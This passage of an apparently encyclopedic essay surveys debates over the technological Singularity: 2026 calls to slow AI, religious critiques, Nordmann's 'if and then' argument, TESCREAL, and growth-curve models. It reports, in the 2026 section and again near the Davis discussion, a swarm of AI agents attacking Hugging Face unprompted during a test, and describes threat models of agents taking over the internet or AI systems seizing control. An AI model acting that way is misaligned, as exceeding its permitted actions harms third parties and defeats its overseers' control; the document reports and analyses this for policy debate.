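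Yudkowsky and Soares have acted on this belief in their own lives, within limits. Soares left the technology industry in 2014 for a third of his former salary. Neither man pays into a retirement account, but they concede in *What does it do to your daily life* that this proves little, because they could already afford to retire. Critics sometimes ask why they don't take out thirty-year loans that they expect never to repay. The two men answer that no bank would lend on those terms if they told the truth, and that they will not lie.

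### The time limits of 2026

Until 2026 most calls for delay came from people outside the leading AI companies. In July of that year an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked to it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that asked his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

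He did not propose to stop training models. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. He described three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same continuing access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
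3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of verifying it.

According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

Other warnings followed that autumn. Their time limits look similar but refer to different events. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress was running out of time to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described the predictions of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who gave three days of talks in November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post on 22 November, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length.

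| Who | Time limit | What might happen by then | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 6 to 12 months | AI agents become able to take over the internet | Slower progress, checked by outsiders |
| Hinton | "Maybe a year" | Congress loses its chance to act | Action by Congress |
| Christiano | 6 to 12 months | AI systems take over | A pause until alignment and security are much better |
| Wang | "The next year" | Human choices have settled much of the future | A departure from the industry's "default path" |

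Amodei and Christiano described how soon a disaster could happen, not when it probably would. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, distinguished the two carefully. He thought an AI able to take over AI research was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, but if nobody slowed the work down, he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028. He had seen no plan likely to make a superintelligence built in 2027 turn out well, and wrote, "We need more time." But he warned against plans that would fail if the crucial events came later than expected.

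Wang was responding to a claim by a mathematician at Anthropic that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang reasoned that AI research takes much less intellect than such a proof, so AI could soon automate it. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified. Even if the proof is correct, Wang's inference is uncertain, because AI research also needs experiments that take time and computing power. Wang himself listed experimentation among the remaining obstacles.

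### What remains of the Singularity

Most of these writers speak of superintelligence or recursive self-improvement rather than the Singularity. Musk is an exception. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reports that he wrote "Welcome to the Singularity" on the day of Wang's post. The newer texts keep Good's mechanism, in which AI improves AI, and part of Vinge's idea of an event horizon. Wang, for example, expected that most fields could advance faster than people can understand or monitor.

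They have dropped Kurzweil's smooth curves and fixed year, and they rely less on the idea of a single break in history. Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement need not begin at an exact time. He distinguishes three points: when people are no longer involved in AI research, when they can no longer change the outcome, and when AI systems are visibly in charge. Someone who says there is a year left may mean a year until any of these.

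The change of vocabulary has made the demand for delay more practical. A legislature can limit the size of a training run or require people to supervise AI systems that do research, but it cannot forbid a break in history. The newer terms also let people discuss the danger without the benefits. Kurzweil's Singularity included long life and an end to scarcity, so anyone who wanted to postpone it had to admit that these would come later too. A bill to ban superintelligence can omit those benefits, but Amodei includes them in his essay, which begins by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

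### Why a short interval makes time valuable

The case for delay is stronger if the Singularity is near, because an extra year of preparation then helps more. Suppose that learning to control a self-improving AI will take between one and eleven years, with every length equally likely. If runaway progress is twenty years away, researchers will finish in time and gain nothing from another year. If it is two years away, they have a one in ten chance of finishing, and another year raises that to two in ten. More money would help too, but part of the work is waiting for a long test to end or a law to pass. When time is this short, delaying the danger by a year may do more good than opening another laboratory.

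Slowing down helps only if it delays dangerous work more than safety research, and if people use the extra time well. Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause failed the second condition because that year's models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believed that even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

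On this view, people should save their delay until the models are nearly dangerous, but then they have to recognise when that is. Mowshowitz notes that if AI is speeding up its own development, a small error about the rate of progress can shift the estimated date a great deal. A company that plans to slow down a year before the danger arrives, but expects it a year too late, will not slow down in time. MIRI's treaty would leave more room for such errors, but it would also stop work on some models that researchers could have studied safely.

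Supporters of delay also disagree about how it should end. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while Christiano wants to wait until alignment and security have improved enough. A fixed period may run out before anyone has solved the problem. If the pause instead depends on a condition, someone has to decide when that condition has been met, and a nervous government might never agree that it has. The longer such a pause lasts, the more changes of government it has to survive in every country that signed.

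### The reply that rivals will not stop

Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban only lets someone else make the advance, and the US administration gave a similar reply in 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing also rejected it, calling Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook". The state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

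The Chinese complaint had some basis in the proposal. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. China would then be agreeing to slow down while behind, which a country has little reason to do unless it fears the technology more than it fears staying behind.

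Without China's agreement, the size of the American lead limits how long the United States can wait. If Chinese companies were nine months behind, American companies could together spend up to nine months on safety before losing first place. Chip restrictions might lengthen the lead, but they might also make an agreement harder to reach, so Amodei's second and third steps partly work against each other.

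Trump's reply assumes that whoever wins the race will control what they build. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner loses everything along with everyone else, so there is no advantage in being first. For someone who thinks control is likely but not certain, whether to race depends on how bad she expects a rival's victory to be compared with a failure of control. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, argued in Common Dreams that the danger threatens China as well, that China is concerned about it, and that it is too early to give up on international policy.

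Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency. In November Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

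Amodei himself uses a version of the rivals argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limits resemble Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, since they would restrict one dangerous process and leave the rest of the field open. He also welcomed the White House's hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline suggests that two governments that reject a slowdown can still agree on a smaller measure.

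### Whose interest a slowdown serves

Many people doubted the motives of executives who asked for a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Alberto mentions readers who took Amodei's essay for marketing, although he took its worries at face value. A coordinated slowdown could also suit a company that was already ahead. Amodei wrote that it would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but smaller competitors might reasonably worry that it would keep them from catching up.

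Goertzel, who had disputed the Singularity Institute's fears in 2010, developed the charge at length in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He found much of what the executives said reasonable, including the claim that the industry was proceeding without adequate care. But he thought their sincere worry was mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. In his account, people in large societies face conflicting demands from themselves and their group, and protect themselves with flattering stories about how well they balance the two. Amodei could therefore believe every word of his essay and still be wrong about why he wrote it. Goertzel applied the same theory to the rivalry between the US and China, and to himself.

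Under this theory, an executive's sincerity is weak evidence that his proposal is fair, but the danger may still be real. People who don't run AI companies have asked for more than Amodei did, though one would expect them to ask for less if the warnings were only a sales technique. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, called for an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a deal with China to make the stop international.

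Fithian also criticised Wang for offering no solution. Wang had called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, but did not say that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it slow down. In a second post, Wang replied to doubts about his position by citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory, including Meta's own, to devote most of its computing power to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Doing so might slow the runaway process, and it would also direct computing power to work that earns money.

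Amodei answered such suspicions by saying that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, but they can check the promise about evaluators, whom Anthropic had begun working with by the end of November. The evaluators' reports could show whether the company follows its stated safety practices, but they could not make a competitor slow down.

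## The case against thinking in these terms at all

People who want to hasten the Singularity, make it safe, prepare for it or delay it all treat it as worth planning around. Some critics think this is a mistake. They may have no firm opinion about whether or when machines will surpass people, because they object to basing present decisions on the prospect. Scholars of religion have asked why the idea attracts people, and a philosopher has described how a mere possibility comes to look like an emergency. Others ask who profits from the sense of emergency, or complain that "Singularity" has too many meanings to guide anyone.

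### The rapture of the nerds

Many evangelical Protestants expect the Rapture, when God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else to face the disasters of the last days. The phrase "the rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a 2012 novel, mocks people who expect computers to do something similar for them. *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (Krüger, 2021) quotes a glossary that defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture". Kurzweil joined in the joke by including a picture of himself as a street prophet of the End Times in *The Singularity Is Near*.

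Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the comparison its best-known academic form. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008), he finds three elements in early Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to be transformed so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in popular science books about robotics and AI. In Moravec's version, for example, the human body is the source of the alienation, the new world is inside a computer, and people get there by having a machine scan their brains.

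Two other features strengthen the likeness: an end that is always near and a chosen few. Writers and scientists have been predicting since the middle of the twentieth century that human-level AI is imminent, as Geraci (2024) points out in *Religion among Robots*. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, thinks most Singularitarians expect that they and other well-connected technical people will be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence. He quotes Moravec's warning that anything that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten".

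The comparison with religion fits some believers much better than others. Good's 1965 paper describes no chosen few and no escape from the body. Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 excluded anyone who hoped to leave other people behind, but Hughes still calls the Singularity Institute the "messianic" version of the movement, because a small group there meant to build a machine that would save everyone. Religions have imagined the end of the world in so many ways that a determined critic can find a match for almost any dramatic forecast.

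In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) compares futurists with Harold Camping, an American preacher who announced that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and moved the date to October when it didn't. The comparison fits forecasters who keep postponing their dates, but Kurzweil moved his earlier. According to Krüger, Kurzweil expected in 1999 that people and machines would have merged by 2099, and in 2005 he changed the date to 2045.

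Hughes is a transhumanist, and he isn't embarrassed by the likeness. The Mormon Transhumanist Association welcomes it, and teaches that technology may fulfil prophecies of resurrection. Most transhumanists are less comfortable with it. In a 2007 survey of the largest transhumanist association, two-thirds of members described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise without a god, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention.

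Kurzweil answers that he argues from data. In *The Singularity Is Near* he granted that his forecasts at least appear similar to religious hopes, but he said he had reached them through his work as an inventor and had not been looking for a substitute for faith. He argued the same way in 2008, when he debated the science journalist John Horgan at a Singularity Summit in San Jose. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls Kurzweil showing slides of accelerating progress in computers and other technologies, and says he replied that there had been little or no progress against cancer or schizophrenia. Horgan exaggerated about cancer, because the American death rate from it had been falling since the early 1990s, but he was right that a chart of computing power does not measure progress in medicine.

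Kurzweil therefore answers only part of the charge with his data, which support his claims about how much computing a dollar will buy. To get from cheap computing to the end of ageing, he needs further arguments about biology and software, for which he has no comparable curve. It is reasonable to ask whether he would find those arguments convincing if he did not want to live for ever.

A belief's likeness to religion does not show whether it is true. Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth in eight months, and that a few thousand people in deep shelters will survive to found a new society. The announcement includes a near end, a chosen few and a new world, but its truth depends on the asteroid's orbit. In ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, Geraci traces the salvation promised by science and technology to Christian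 theology. He may be right about the hope's origin, but technology can still fulfill a hope that began in religion.

Some critics do draw the stronger conclusion. The theologian William Grassie, quoted in a brief from CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences, dismisses the movement as "science fiction as social movement". Krüger is more careful and says he is not judging whether a Singularity is feasible, but he still concludes that it is "a cultural rather than a technological idea". His evidence shows that the idea has a cultural history, but he would have to judge its feasibility to rule out that it is also a sound technological forecast.

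The comparison is better evidence about believers than about the forecast itself. If a forecast promises escape from death, people will tend to accept it whether or not the evidence is good, so the number and confidence of its supporters should persuade an outsider less than usual. The comparison also suggests watching how supporters behave, since even a small group, Hughes warns, can do serious harm if its members think ordinary laws and goals have become pointless. The early Singularitarians moved partly toward this view when they called other people's research moot, though they drew the peaceful conclusion that they should write software.

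David Wood makes a similar psychological argument against the critics. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, the chapter before his discussion of urgency, he suggests that some of them reject the idea because they dread human extinction, or want to believe that the human mind is too special for a machine to match. Each side can therefore attribute the other's opinion to a fear of death, but even if both are right, that would not show what machines will be able to do.

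### How an "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the most careful case against this way of thinking in *If and Then* (2007), which is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement but also discusses Kurzweil's curves and Bostrom's views on AI. Nordmann describes arguments that begin with something that might happen and end with a consequence that needs attention now, with people ceasing along the way to treat the event as merely possible.

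His clearest example is ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing soon is already complicit in murder. Andreessen similarly accuses people who hold AI back of murder.

An argument for making the Singularity a priority can go wrong in the same way:

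1. If engineers build a machine that designs machines better than people can, an intelligence explosion might follow.
2. If it did, the first machine's goals might decide what happens to everyone.
3. The first machine's goals will decide what happens to everyone.
4. We must therefore settle those goals now, and people who work on anything else are neglecting the future of humanity.

The first two statements are reasonable. The third leaves out both conditions and changes "might" to "will" without any new evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a machine will exist this century, a 40 per cent chance that an explosion would then follow, and a 50 per cent chance that the machine's goals would then be decisive. She should give the third statement a 10 per cent chance. That may justify a lot of work, but she would have to defend it as a response to a 10 per cent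 chance and compare it with other work the same people could do.

Nordmann describes several ways in which the condition gets lost, one of which is extrapolating from past progress. He quotes draft minutes from a workshop on connecting brains to computers. In 2002, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. That forecast depends almost entirely on the kind of growth assumed. If patients gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, they would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020, far slower than speech. If their speed instead multiplied by twenty every four years, they would overtake speech before 2014.

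Nordmann was too sceptical in thinking this prospect remote. In 2023, two research groups in California reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into words at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The workshop's date was too early, but its hope was not absurd. Still, the implants pick up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat, not thoughts, a distinction Nordmann had insisted on.

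People also drop the condition when they make doubters prove their case. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could turn out false, so people should consider the possibility that intelligent machines will exist by then. Nordmann compares this to creationists who demand a place in schools because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom, who in the quoted passage asks readers only to consider a possibility. That takes little time, and uncertainty is a good enough reason to do it. But putting the possibility ahead of other causes requires evidence that it is likely enough, and the doubters' failure to disprove it is not such evidence.

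Nordmann also complains that people confuse what the laws of physics allow with what engineers can build. For example, Chalmers's remark that human brains are probably nowhere near the limits set by physics gives some reason to think that a much greater intelligence is possible, but it is no guide to how to make one or how long the work would take.

He contrasts this with global warming. The public and politicians, he writes, first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any breakthrough in basic science, and then looked for ways to slow it rather than asking philosophers to work out the ethics of life under water.

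His practical worry is that ethical concern is scarce. Ethicists discuss machines that might read minds, while surgeons already implant electrodes that relieve tremor or severe depression and can instantly change a patient's mood. These devices raise questions about dependence and control for actual patients. Researchers have since run experiments on the separate question of whether talk of distant dangers takes attention away from present ones.

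Nordmann also doubts that people can judge a future in which they have become something very different. They can imagine being a better pianist because they know what practice does. To imagine a better kind of human being, he thinks, they treat a person as a machine with separate functions and increase one of them, such as intelligence. In a footnote he allows that transhumanists might welcome the Singularity because it would surprise them completely, as falling in love does. But someone who welcomes it for that reason cannot also promise that it will be an improvement.

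#### Roache's reply

In *Ethics, speculation, and values*, Roache (2008) answers that banning speculative questions would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She calls the dispute over speculation a "red herring" and argues that ethicists and scientists should focus on maximising what is most valuable, and need not restrict themselves to what is current or most likely.

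If concern is scarce, it seems right to direct it where it does the most good, and that may be toward something unlikely. A town might reasonably hold a flood drill before it repaints the library, even if it will probably never flood. But Roache's principle is demanding, because someone has to estimate how likely the speculative event is and how much early thought would help, and people tend to leave out these estimates when they drop the "if". As a compromise, the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald suggests examining how well founded the assumptions about the future are before building an ethical argument on them.

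*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds a defence of speculation that does not depend on the forecast coming true. It argues that imagining future machines can bring out values people would otherwise overlook and lead them to ask new questions. Nordmann accepts much of this. He likes philosophers' thought experiments and asks only that people not mistake them for foresight.

Nordmann's own test gives a different answer about AI now from the one he gave in 2007. He suggests judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by looking at the present, for example at whether the imagined future already guides funded research. In 2026 the largest AI companies are funding systems that help to build their successors, so recursive self-improvement passes his test. Someone who follows Nordmann can therefore study those systems and argue about who should supervise them, while still rejecting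 claims that depend on what superintelligence would do with the stars.

### Who gains from the hurry

A forecast that makes one kind of work urgent also makes the people who do that work more important. Several recent critics start from this fact and ask who gets left out.

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space, the Rationalists are the community around LessWrong, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.) Gebru and Torres argue that these movements supply much of the motive for building AGI, and that their ideal of a better kind of being descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On their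 account, the race to build AGI concentrates power in the organisations that run it, which avoid accountability by talking about safety and benefit to all humanity. They say the resulting harm falls on marginalised groups, whom existing AI systems already harm and whom nobody consulted about whether AGI should exist.

The science writer Adam Becker criticises technology billionaires in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Horgan, who describes the book and a talk Becker gave about it, these men already have money and power and now also want more life, intelligence and territory. In the talk, Becker showed a clip of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, saying that people who stay on Earth will have to limit their numbers and energy use, and that moving into space would solve this. Becker also criticises longtermism for putting trillions of people who might one day live across the galaxy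 ahead of people alive today. Horgan thinks longtermism lets the billionaires present their ambitions as altruism, and he objects to their expecting taxpayers to support those ambitions.

In another clip, Altman answers a question about climate change by saying that dealing with it "will not be particularly difficult" with a really powerful superintelligence. Horgan replies that the data centres needed for AI are making the problem worse. Altman's answer is a good example of what worried Nordmann. The data centres use energy whether or not superintelligence arrives, but superintelligence can help with the climate only if it arrives and people then do what it recommends.

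Davis goes further and argues that the Singularity helps establish the corporation as the highest authority over social life. He thinks both enthusiasts and doomsayers describe AI as a force that develops by itself, which hides the decisions of the people who pay for it. He wants the public to ask these people, "To what purpose? For whose benefit?" He points to the investor Peter Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any state's territory, where companies could escape taxes and regulation. In his view, executives hope to eventually merge with their machines and keep their power forever.

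This plausibly explains some investments. Google, for instance, founded a company in 2013 with the stated aim of solving death. It is a much weaker explanation of why companies build AI, because they can want to sell software without seeking immortality. Davis also defines the Singularity as the total merger of human consciousness with technology. Good's mechanism requires no such merger, so most of Davis's argument about immortality does not apply to it. Davis wrote in 2021 that AI systems could not yet work without human operation or intervention. In 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so, which makes his remark out of date and his question about who decides more pressing.

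Thomas (2024) argues in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that transhumanists often expect such radical change that present social conditions seem irrelevant to them, but that those conditions will affect what people build and who gets it. If a company develops a drug that adds thirty years to life and charges $200,000 a year for it, the price matters as much to most people as the discovery. Thomas adds that transhumanists tend to leave enhancement to individual choice, which makes each person responsible for the result. However, a worker whose employer prefers enhanced staff may have little freedom to refuse.

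#### Guilt by association

The main objection to the idea of TESCREAL is that it condemns people for their associations. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist, but so was Karl Pearson, who developed the standard measure of correlation. Statisticians can use it without sharing his views about race. Gebru and Torres would have to show that an old prejudice affects a present argument or product, as it might if a company chose its measure of intelligence carelessly. The history gives them a reason to look for such cases, but they still have to find them.

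The seven movements also disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky, who helped found the Rationalist community, wants to shut AI down, while other heirs of transhumanism want to build it as fast as they can. Gebru and Torres can reply that these people share a vision of utopia through AGI and disagree mainly about how to reach it safely. This is true of many of them, but less true of someone who gives to effective altruist charities to buy mosquito nets, and the acronym includes her too.

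Hughes's history gives some support to both sides. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, and Hughes wanted universal health care to pay for enhancements. He also says that almost all transhumanists firmly defend reproductive freedom, which the eugenicists denied. Yet he reports that libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board in 2009, and that with Thiel's money they came to dominate the movement. Hughes belonged to the losing wing, so he may overstate how completely it lost. If he is broadly right, critics who judge transhumanists by their richest backers have a good idea of who holds power, though they misjudge most members.

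As with the executives who asked for a slowdown, an obvious motive does not make a claim false. A roofer who warns that a roof is about to leak would profit from the repair, so the owner should get a second opinion before paying him, but she should not assume the roof is sound.

The political critics have a stronger case when they ask who should decide. The five premises of the urgency argument don't imply that the decision belongs to the people who first accepted them. Someone could believe that the Singularity is near and enormously important, and conclude that it is therefore too important to leave to a handful of companies and their donors.

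### Too many meanings for one word

Anyone who wants to act on the Singularity has to know what it is, but its supporters define it differently. Kurzweil defined it in 2005 as a period of rapid and deep change. In a later passage that CTNS quotes, he calls merging with superintelligence "the core of my definition". Wood uses the word for the arrival of AGI, while the Collisons used it for an economic turning point. According to Krüger, the physicist Frank Tipler equates God with a final singularity at the end of the universe and regards the technological one as a small event on the way.

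These differences would matter to a headmistress who reads that the Singularity will arrive in 2030 and wonders what to teach. If the writer means an economic turning point with many new companies, she might add a course on running a business. If he means AGI that can do most office work, that course may be a waste of time. If he means that minds beyond human understanding will control events, she has no way to tell which subjects will be useful. She cannot act on the prediction until she knows which he means, and once he has explained that, the word "Singularity" adds nothing.

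Because "Singularity" is vague, people can also use evidence for a mild claim to support a drastic one. Stripe's figures for new companies are good evidence that AI is changing business. If someone calls that change the start of the Singularity, readers who know the word from Vinge or Yudkowsky may take the same figures as evidence that the human era is ending. People may also make the opposite mistake. If an executive announces that the Singularity has arrived and daily life doesn't change, they may decide that the serious warnings were empty too.

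Wood concedes much of this. He lists "Singularity Term Overloading" among the bad habits of enthusiasts, along with hype, complacency about risk, and certainty about the date or the outcome. He argues that critics are also wrong to dismiss the idea because some of its supporters express it badly. This is fair, but his own use of the term does not remove the difficulty. A machine could match all human thinking abilities without surpassing them or improving itself, so AGI might arrive without anything that Good or Vinge would have recognised as a runaway.

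Vague words can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how little money makes a person poor, but a government can choose an income line and help everyone below it. People who worry about the Singularity can likewise name the event they have in mind. Most safety researchers and campaigners for delay have already changed their vocabulary this way, so the complaint about vagueness has little force against them. It is a stronger objection to anyone who announces that the Singularity has begun without saying what evidence would show that it hasn't.

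Gebru and Torres raise a version of the complaint that still applies when the terms change. They argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because its builders have not defined what it is supposed to do. An engineer can test a bridge designed to carry 40 tonnes by putting 40 tonnes on it, but she could not test one designed to carry any load. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks. Companies are unlikely to give up general systems, since customers want them, but inspectors can still apply part of the advice by checking whether a system will break into other computers or help someone make a virus, without first deciding whether to call it AGI. They will still miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and there are more of these to miss in a system that can do more kinds of things.

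## Whether progress would run away

Machines could surpass people without runaway progress. But if the takeoff were slow, people could deal with the machines' faults as they appeared, and the urgency argument would lose most of its time pressure. That pressure depends on progress continuing to speed up, which in turn depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### The growth equation

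The dispute is easier to follow with an equation:

dy/dt = k·y^p

Here y is the level a technology has reached, dy/dt is how fast that level is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p sets how strongly the present level affects further progress. If y starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, the technology at first improves by 10 per cent a year whatever the value of p, but its later course depends greatly on p.

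| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 2.25 |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | about 2.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | no finite value |

If p is below 1, the technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With p = 2, the level is 2 after five years, 10 after nine years, and 100 about five weeks before the ten-year mark. Solomonoff's speed explosion also has p = 2, because its doubling time halves with each doubling.

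An exponent slightly above 1 is not necessarily alarming. With p = 1.1 and the same starting pace, growth would take a century to reach infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so people who expect an intelligence explosion need to claim only that p stays above 1 until machines are far more intelligent than people.

The exponent also depends on what y measures. If a chess program's computing power doubles every year, and each doubling adds 50 points to its rating, the power grows exponentially (p = 1) but the rating grows linearly (p = 0). Writers who seem to disagree about runaway progress are sometimes measuring different things.

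### A population curve that reached infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted an equation of this kind to the human population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster's group thought people were different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could improve its living conditions and grow faster. A curve with p of about 2 fitted the 24 estimates of world population they collected, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of 7 per cent.

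The curve reached infinity late in 2026. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact date, Friday 13 November, was a joke based on von Foerster's birthday.

The formula divides 179 by the number of years left raised to the power 0.99, which gives the population in billions. At the start of 2000, with 26.87 years left, it gives 6.9 billion.

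| Start of year | Curve (billions) | Actual, roughly (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Writers disagree about when the curve failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing gap to the late 1970s. But a 1987 *Science* article, listed on Stuart Umpleby's website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994.

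Both accounts can be right, because one concerns the rate of growth and the other the total population. World population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s and then slowed, while the rate needed to stay on the curve kept rising, to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The actual rate fell below the needed rate in the mid-1970s, but the total was still above the curve then and took about twenty more years to fall to it. By 2020 the population needed to grow by 14 per cent a year to stay on the curve, and it was growing by about 1 per cent.

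The curve failed because people began to have fewer children. Prosperity no longer produced larger families as incomes rose, girls stayed in school longer and contraception spread. Von Foerster's group had used the curve to argue for population control, aiming for an average of just over two children per family. The world average has since fallen close to that, mostly because couples wanted fewer children, though some governments imposed limits.

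Yakovenko repeated the fit with data up to 2023. He found that population followed the same kind of curve from 1700 to 2000, one that reaches infinity in 2030, but clearly departed from it after 2000. He predicts that population will instead peak in 2030 at about 8.2 billion. The United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s, so his fit is more reliable as a description of past growth than as a forecast.

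The episode shows that p can change. A curve that had fitted nearly two thousand years of data was badly wrong within sixty years, because the mechanism behind it stopped working. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) draws a different lesson from the same history. In his account, a larger population produced more ideas, and those ideas supported a larger population. When population growth slowed, the Singularity was in effect cancelled. He suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. A company that wants more human researchers has to wait for people to grow up and study, but it could get more machine researchers by buying more computers.

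### What Chalmers's argument establishes

Chalmers argued for the feedback without trying to measure it. His argument assumes that a system more intelligent than its designers is also better than they were at designing intelligent systems, by at least a corresponding amount. Suppose that people build a machine 10 per cent more capable than themselves, and it builds one 10 per cent more capable than itself. If this continues, the 25th machine is more than ten times as capable as the people who built the first.

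Critics often object that intelligence has no single scale on which "10 per cent more" makes sense. Chalmers replied that the argument needs only some capacity, such as skill at programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of it. If other abilities that people care about tend to rise with that capacity, they will improve too. This answers the objection about scales but doesn't show that the abilities do rise together, since a machine could become excellent at writing software while remaining mediocre at biology.

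He also recognised that returns might diminish. If the second step improves the machines by 5 per cent, the third by 2.5 per cent, and so on, they level off about 21 per cent above the starting point. The proportion premise rules this out, so anyone who expects diminishing returns will reject the premise.

Even with constant steps, the argument implies a sequence of machines but doesn't establish how long each would take to build. If each generation takes a year, capability grows exponentially. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite sequence takes two years, as with Solomonoff's doublings. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the 25th step alone takes almost 17 million years. Chalmers needed further reasons, such as the speed of computers, to think that machines far more capable than people would follow within decades.

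### The 1998 exchange with Vinge

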